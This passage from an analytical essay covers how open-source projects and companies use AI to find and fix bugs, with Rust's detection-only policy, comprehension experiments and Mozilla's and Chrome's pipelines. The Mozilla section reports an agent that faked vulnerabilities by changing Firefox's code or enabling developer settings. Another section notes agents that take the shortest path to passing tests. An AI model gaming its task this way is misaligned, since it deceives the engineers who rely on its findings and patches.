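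The *Agent instructions* seem to go further than the policy here by asking contributors to disclose whether an idea came from the AI. This disclosure would give reviewers useful information, but it relies on contributors remembering and admitting where an idea came from.

Reviewers can also test directly whether contributors understand their changes. The Rust Project's guide suggests asking whoever submits a borderline AI-written change to reproduce the bug, explain the change in their own words, identify edge cases, and add or justify tests. The same questions would work for a fix typed by hand. A contributor could still get the answers from a chatbot, but a reviewer who asks follow-up questions is more likely to notice than one who only reads the code.

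### Does writing code preserve understanding?

Experiments mostly support the Rust teams' belief that people understand code better when they write it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One was an agent that edited the code directly, and students could accept or reject its edits. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write the code themselves or adapt the examples.

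The agent's users finished faster and met more of the game's requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent's users did only slightly better, despite starting with better code, and did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version. This is good evidence that approving an AI's edits is a poor substitute for writing code, at least for students who didn't know questions were coming. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

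*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured something closer to a maintainer's work. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with help from a language model, then looked for errors that the experimenter had inserted into both. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone, and took 20% less time. The difference in errors found is modest, but participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

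Part of the benefit may come from spending longer with the code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of students who had used AI couldn't recall any line of their own program, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. But on one task, the students without AI also worked longer, averaging 11.4 minutes compared with 5.9 for those with AI.

Typing out an AI's code by hand doesn't seem to teach people more than pasting it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave a random half an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, with the largest gap on questions about debugging, and wasn't significantly faster. Nine of its members pasted in the AI's code and another nine typed it out by hand. Those who typed took longer but scored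 about the same on the quiz as those who pasted.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four of the patterns they found bear on Rust's rule:

| How developers used the AI | Number of developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
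| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

Rust's policy allows AI to check code, as in the second row, which has the lowest scores. It normally forbids submitting code produced as in the fourth row, which has the highest. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more skilled. Still, the results fit the idea that effort to understand the code matters more than whether a person or AI wrote it, and a person can avoid that effort even when AI only finds the problems.

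Using AI to explain code may not make up for the understanding that people lose by not writing it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who read code with AI help scored 3.22 out of 4 on comprehension questions, and those without it scored 3.23. The people with AI help also reacted 11.2% more slowly to a signal used to measure mental workload. But most scores were close to the maximum, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit on harder code.

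These experiments used small tasks, and many of the participants were students. A Rust maintainer with years of experience has much more knowledge to draw on when reading an AI's patch. The experiments also didn't compare a detection-only rule with letting AI write fixes for people to review. To do that, researchers could give everyone the same AI bug report, have half write the fix and half review an AI's fix, and compare how many in each group notice when the report is wrong.

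### Rules that nobody can fully enforce

The policy acknowledges that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It aims to "remove plausible deniability", so that anyone who breaks a rule has to do so knowingly. Lying about AI use can lead to a warning and eventually a ban, but reviewers don't have to investigate who wrote what. The policy also warns them that writing style is not evidence, because people often wrongly accuse non-native English speakers and neurodivergent people of using AI.

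The rules on reviews should be easier to enforce than the rule on writing code, because anyone reading a pull request can see whether a reviewer endorsed an AI's comment, though not how carefully they considered it. Readers can't tell whether a contributor wrote a fix unaided, so the rule on writing code mostly burdens honest contributors.

Some contributors object to the policy in the project's discussion thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*. One, who has submitted more than 100 pull requests over more than a decade, argues that the policy creates a "presumption of inferiority" around AI-assisted work and that reviewers should instead judge each contribution on its merits. The contributor also finds it patronising that the project directs requests for review to a channel called "llm-mentoring".

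The complaint has some merit, because an expert who uses AI may understand a change better than a beginner who types every line. The experiment lets experts submit such work, but they need to find a willing reviewer first. Judging only the code wouldn't satisfy Nelson either, since a good patch doesn't show that its author can explain or help maintain it.

Another contributor has a repetitive strain injury in both wrists and uses AI autocompletion to avoid typing. The policy treats autocompletion like any other AI output, so even trivial suggestions require disclosure. Someone replying in the thread concedes that this is "probably overboard".

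No published figures yet show how the policy has worked since August. The project labels AI-created pull requests and discusses them in a private channel, where members can record whether contributors are doing useful things, learning and coming back. It also plans to survey maintainers and recent contributors. Neither the records nor the survey will show whether reviewers have become less careful. To find out, the project could track what share of AI comments reviewers endorse, how many endorsed comments turn out to be right, and how many bugs people find without AI.

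### Where LLVM, QEMU and Zig draw the line

Other projects with similar worries have chosen different rules. They include LLVM, which Rust's compiler uses to produce machine code; QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another; and Zig, a programming language.

| | May AI find bugs? | May AI comment on patches? | May AI write fixes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Yes, if a person verifies them | Yes, but only as advice | Trivial changes and a limited experiment |
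| LLVM | Yes, if a person reviews the report | Only if a person reviews the comments first | Yes, if the contributor reviews them |
| QEMU, before the May 2026 proposal | Yes | Not covered | No |
| QEMU, as proposed in May 2026 | Yes | Not covered | Up to 20 lines, or more by agreement |
| Zig | No | No | No |

LLVM is looser than Rust about fixes but stricter about findings. In Rust, an approved bot can post a comment that a reviewer may later endorse. In LLVM, a person has to check the comment before anyone else sees it, which saves authors from reading false alarms. LLVM's general principle is that the benefit of a contribution has to outweigh the reviewing effort it demands. LLVM also forbids AI fixes for problems labelled "good first issue", because newcomers are supposed to learn from them.

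QEMU's earlier rule limited AI almost entirely to detection, but for a legal reason. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project considered the copyright status of AI output too uncertain for that. In the patch *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, Bonzini (2026) proposed allowing AI to write tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. He argued that projects that accept AI-written code have not had serious legal trouble so far.

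The proposed limit of 20 lines would cover many ordinary fixes, since the median fix for a Coverity finding in the Linux kernel was three lines long. It would also let contributors use AI to write the check for missing customer records, which would not count as trivial under Rust's rule. Contributors would still have to understand and explain the change. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, was less keen on AI-written documentation. He argued that documentation should record what people intended the code to do, and that text AI derives from the code can't do that.

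Zig's *Code of Conduct* is the strictest. It bans using AI to find bugs and sharing ideas from an AI brainstorm, even in one's own words. The ban on sharing ideas closes a gap in Rust's policy by covering fixes that AI thought of and a person wrote, though Zig can't see what people do in private either. *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy* (De Deyne, 2026) quotes the project's reason, which is that its team reviews contributions mainly to help new contributors become trusted ones.

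The ban may keep some useful code out of Zig. Developers of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs and was acquired by Anthropic in December 2025, made compilation four times faster in their own version of Zig. According to Willison (2026), they don't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban, although a Zig developer has given other reasons for not accepting it. The ban on using AI to find bugs seems harder to justify, because attackers can still use AI to search Zig's code for flaws.

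## Programmes in which AI supplies the fix as well

Rust restricts AI-written fixes and Zig bans them, but in 2026 several large companies set out to give maintainers more help with repairs. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's blog, argues for this kind of help. The programmes differ widely in how much of the repair they leave to AI, and in some of them people still write nearly all of it.

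### Ninety-nine reports from thousands of findings

Wolf and Cochran describe a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, started with thousands of unchecked findings from AI and ended up sending 99 private reports to the maintainers of six open-source projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the steps:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned each project's code.
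2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that the remaining problems were real, and worked out a specific solution for each.
4. The maintainers received a private report and decided what to do.

By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of those fixes had reached a release. On this account, people verified the findings and drafted the solutions, and the maintainers made the repairs, so AI did little more than detect the problems.

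Maintainers had less control over which problems they were told about. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 5% of the raw findings reached them. Many of the rest were presumably duplicates or false alarms, but the maintainers had to trust GitHub and Microsoft about that.

The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. Each project received 16 or 17 reports on average, so each report took roughly an hour if one person did the checking. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. The pilot moved much of that work from open-source maintainers to Microsoft's staff.

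It's less clear that the suggested fixes made the difference. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said the bottleneck is now fixing bugs rather than finding them, because fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. But Stenberg reports that at curl, checking a report usually takes longer than fixing the bug. The pilot can't settle this, because a person had checked every report and every report came with a suggested fix. Sending half of the checked reports without a fix would have shown how much each contributed.

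Microsoft also had a product to promote, since it announced its next security model, MAI Cyber 2, at the same time. It has used the MDASH system on the Linux kernel too, where 59 bug reports led to 38 merged fixes, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026).

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a more ambitious programme in June 2026. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the company's engineers use OpenAI's models to search a project's code, check the findings before a maintainer sees them, and submit patches. In the first week they worked on 19 projects and opened 64 pull requests. By 22 June, maintainers had merged 37 of these and the other 27 were still open (Trail of Bits, 2026). The engineers also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which maintainers had closed with a fix, and reported other bugs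 privately.

Some of the 64 pull requests added tests, security scans or new features rather than fixing bugs, and Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been fixes. It credits its engineers with the patches but doesn't say how much of the code the models wrote.

Some maintainers didn't need the patches, only an accurate, well-explained report. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, and its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Many volunteers couldn't set aside their other work to respond that quickly.

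Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* page has later totals for 72 code bases:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 |
| Issues awaiting a patch | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches merged | 472 |
| Patches still open | 207 |

Two thirds of the issues had no patch, although the programme promises "patches, not just findings". For those issues, maintainers had only a report, though a professional had checked it.

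Maintainers had merged about 70% of the patches. The merged and open patches add up to the full 679, so either maintainers had rejected none or the tally omits rejected patches. A count of rejected and rewritten patches would be a better measure of human control than the number merged. One maintainer said the patches needed "minor tweaks", so at least some people weren't merging them unchanged.

That quotation comes from testimonials that Trail of Bits chose to publish. Selected maintainers also get six months of ChatGPT Pro from OpenAI, and both organisers benefit commercially if the programme looks successful. The praise is therefore weaker evidence than the merged patches, which are easy to verify.

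The programme gives maintainers some influence over the search. One maintainer praised an initial conversation about which parts of the code had received little attention. Written guidance also helps. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless told how to judge severity, and that security documentation from PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false positives. A project that writes down what it counts as a vulnerability can therefore influence thousands of AI judgements without reading them.

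### How Mozilla repaired Firefox

In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Including bugs from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. It had fixed 31 in April 2025, according to TechCrunch's *How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity* (2026).

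*How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes the process, based on an interview with Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead. Mozilla gives an AI agent a file and tells it that the file contains a security bug. The agent writes a web page meant to trigger the bug and opens it in a version of Firefox that detects memory errors. If nothing happens, the agent tries again, and one bug took 14 attempts. Mozilla keeps a finding only if the page causes a crash.

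A separate agent then checks for cheating, because the searching agent sometimes created a vulnerability by changing Firefox's own code, or turned on settings that only developers use. Another agent drafts a patch, and the system rebuilds Firefox and opens the page again to see whether the crash is gone.

Grinstead told TechCrunch that one engineer still wrote each patch Mozilla released for these bugs, and another reviewed it. Mozilla asked AI for a patch each time but usually couldn't use the code directly, so the engineer used it as a model. Rust's policy similarly allows a contributor to study an AI's solution and then write their own.

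In one case Vo describes, the AI's patch fixed the reported bug, but an experienced engineer recognised that the same mistake existed in several related places and expanded the patch to cover them. Retesting couldn't have revealed those other mistakes, because the AI's patch had already stopped the original crash. The engineer worked out a different fix despite already having the AI's, which is good evidence of human control in that case, though one example can't show how often this happened.

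The approach also needed a lot of people. More than 100 contributed code, and Mozilla mentions long days over several months. curl's security team had seven members, so it couldn't assign a writer and a reviewer to each of hundreds of bugs a month.

Mozilla has no general ban on AI-written code, but its *Firefox AI Coding Policy* requires contributors to understand and be able to explain every change they submit. It describes the reviewer's job as double-checking "the work of a human, not the output of a tool". If the contributor hasn't worked to understand the fix, the reviewer becomes the first person to think about it.

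### Chrome's AI-drafted fixes

Google gives AI more of the repair work. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome browser's security team uses AI to draft candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities:

1. An automated system discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce each bug, assigns a severity and sends it to the developer responsible for that code.
2. One agent drafts several fixes, and a "critic" agent judges which is best. They revise the code in a loop that imitates human code review.
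3. Other agents write tests and check that they work on the systems Chrome supports.
4. A developer reviews the result.

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. It doesn't say how many of those fixes AI drafted, or how often developers rejected, rewrote or later reversed an AI's fix. Like OpenAI and Microsoft, Google sells the kind of AI it is describing.

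| | Who checked the findings | Who wrote the fixes | Who approved them | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft | Microsoft researchers | Maintainers, using the researchers' solutions | Maintainers | 55 for 99 reports |
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits engineers | Trail of Bits engineers or maintainers | Maintainers | 472 of 679 patches |
| Firefox 150 | AI agents, by reproducing crashes | Mozilla engineers, with AI drafts as models | A second engineer | All 271 bugs |
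| Chrome 149 and 150 | Increasingly an automated system | AI drafted most candidates | Google's developers | 1,072 bugs, however fixed |

By the time a Chrome developer opens an AI-drafted fix, software has provisionally confirmed the bug, rated its severity and selected a repair. Developers can change the severity rating and presumably reject the repair. But unless they recheck that work, they decide only whether to merge.

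### What a supplied fix makes easier

A patch can make a finding easier to check, especially if it comes with a test. If the test fails on the original code and passes on the patched code, a maintainer knows that the fault exists and that the patch removes at least that symptom. The patch also identifies the suspect lines. Some programmers at Google previewed Tricorder's suggested fixes for this reason, and then apparently made the repair themselves.

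Most of this benefit comes from the test, which a detection-only rule can allow. The Rust project already lets AI agents write a failing test for a soundness bug, but tells them to stop before planning a fix. In the billing example, AI could write a test with a customer whose record is missing and show that the program crashes. A person would then decide whether to skip the record or find out where it went.

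An AI-written patch helps most when nobody has time to write one. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) recalls that he used to fix reported bugs only when he had the time and patience. He now estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he gets for SwiftTerm, a code library for building text terminals. He is grateful for them because each one shows that a user hit a real problem and gives him something to start from. If a contributor disappears, he can finish the patch himself.

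For Stoakes, AI-written kernel patches only added to the work. A patch relieves a maintainer only if checking it takes less work than writing one. That is more likely in Patch the Planet, where a security engineer has spent a week on the code and can answer questions, than when a stranger sends code without understanding it.

de Icaza reduces the work by running two AI reviewers on a patch before he reads it line by line. He says they find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. This probably improves the code, but it also means that one AI may have written the patch and others criticised it before he has formed a view of his own. He still considers it his job to decide what goes into the library.

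### Approving a fix instead of working one out

Someone who has only a bug report has to ask what caused the fault and how the code ought to behave. If the report comes with a patch, they can ask the narrower question of whether anything looks wrong with the patch. A patch can pass both that review and its own test while leaving the cause in place, as the two-line check for missing customer records would.

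de Icaza sees this tendency in real contributions. AI agents often take the shortest path to passing a test, he writes, without considering the rest of the library. Mozilla's policy similarly warns that AI tools make it easy to produce code that "looks right without being right".

How much this matters depends on how good the AI's patches are and how carefully people review them. Suppose engineers write fixes for 100 bugs and get ten wrong, and their reviewers catch half of the mistakes. Five bad fixes get through. Now suppose AI drafts the fixes instead and gets 20 wrong. If somebody correctly redoes every fix that a reviewer rejects, the number of bad fixes that get through is

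20 × (1 − share of bad drafts that reviewers catch).

The reviewers have to catch 75% of the bad drafts to match the engineers' result. If they catch only 40%, 12 bad fixes get through.

They would have time to be careful. If writing a fix takes two hours and reviewing one takes 30 minutes, having engineers write the fixes takes 250 hours, including review. Reviewing the AI's drafts takes 50 hours, and redoing 15 rejected ones adds about 38. The project could use some of the roughly 160 hours it saves for longer reviews, or to look for the same mistake elsewhere, as the Firefox engineer did. It could also just merge fixes faster, which would look like the better choice if progress were measured by the number of bugs repaired.

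If AI improves until it gets only five of the 100 fixes wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will do as well as the engineers did. A project might reasonably accept that for routine bugs, but the low error rate would come from the AI, and the reviewer would still be rubber-stamping. The error rate alone therefore doesn't prove whether people are in control.

### What 3,100 documents can and can't show

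*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied what programmers have written about these changes. Some fear "cognitive surrender", in which developers stop building the understanding that reviewing code used to require. Others think human review may no longer be necessary.

The researchers collected 38,709 public documents, mostly Reddit discussions, plus blog posts and other articles. They used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, kept those from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from the roughly 9,100 that remained. Three AI "coders" then labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. One coder was neutral, another looked for ways AI might harm review, and the third looked for ways it might help. From nearly 5,000 labels, the researchers built a theory by hand with 67 proposed relationships,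 such as one factor increasing another.

Their main conclusion is that whether review gets better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and how a team organises its reviews, not on AI itself. The Firefox case fits this, because Mozilla had AI-drafted fixes for its bugs but still assigned an engineer to write each patch.

Opinions are useful for discovering how something might happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Programmers can say that they read AI-written code less carefully, but they can't count the bugs they missed, and Tufano's experiment suggests that their confidence is a poor guide. The 3,100 documents also aren't independent observations, because writers repeat each other. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that early adopters and companies selling AI tools write more than their share of the documents, and that AI may have written some of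 them. They present the result as a theory for others to test.

They also examined public pull requests on GitHub, where the evidence is mixed. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that people merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. This suggests developers became more careful. But they also cite an earlier study by Yu and others, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

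Whether agent-written code counts as independently reviewed can depend on how researchers define a reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a patch, reads it and merges it. The patch has had independent human review only if the developer counts as a reviewer rather than as the author. Agarwal and colleagues compared agent-written pull requests with human-written ones and found that which group gets more independent review depends on this choice. Neither definition measures how carefully the developer read the patch.

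Experiments come closer to measuring that, but they tested related questions. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* tested whether people accept incorrect revisions, but did not compare this with writing a fix from a bug report alone. Balepur and colleagues compared approving an agent's edits with writing code, but their students were building a game rather than fixing a bug. Meta's trials of AI-written patches measured how long reviews took, not how many bad patches passed review.

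Patch the Planet could provide a more direct comparison, because it has more confirmed bugs than patches. Trail of Bits could choose at random which maintainers receive a report with a test and which also receive a patch. After a few months, engineers who don't know which bugs came with patches could check whether each fix removed the cause, whether the same mistake remained in nearby code, and whether the maintainer could explain the fix. Trail of Bits could also record the maintainers' hours to measure how much time the patches saved.
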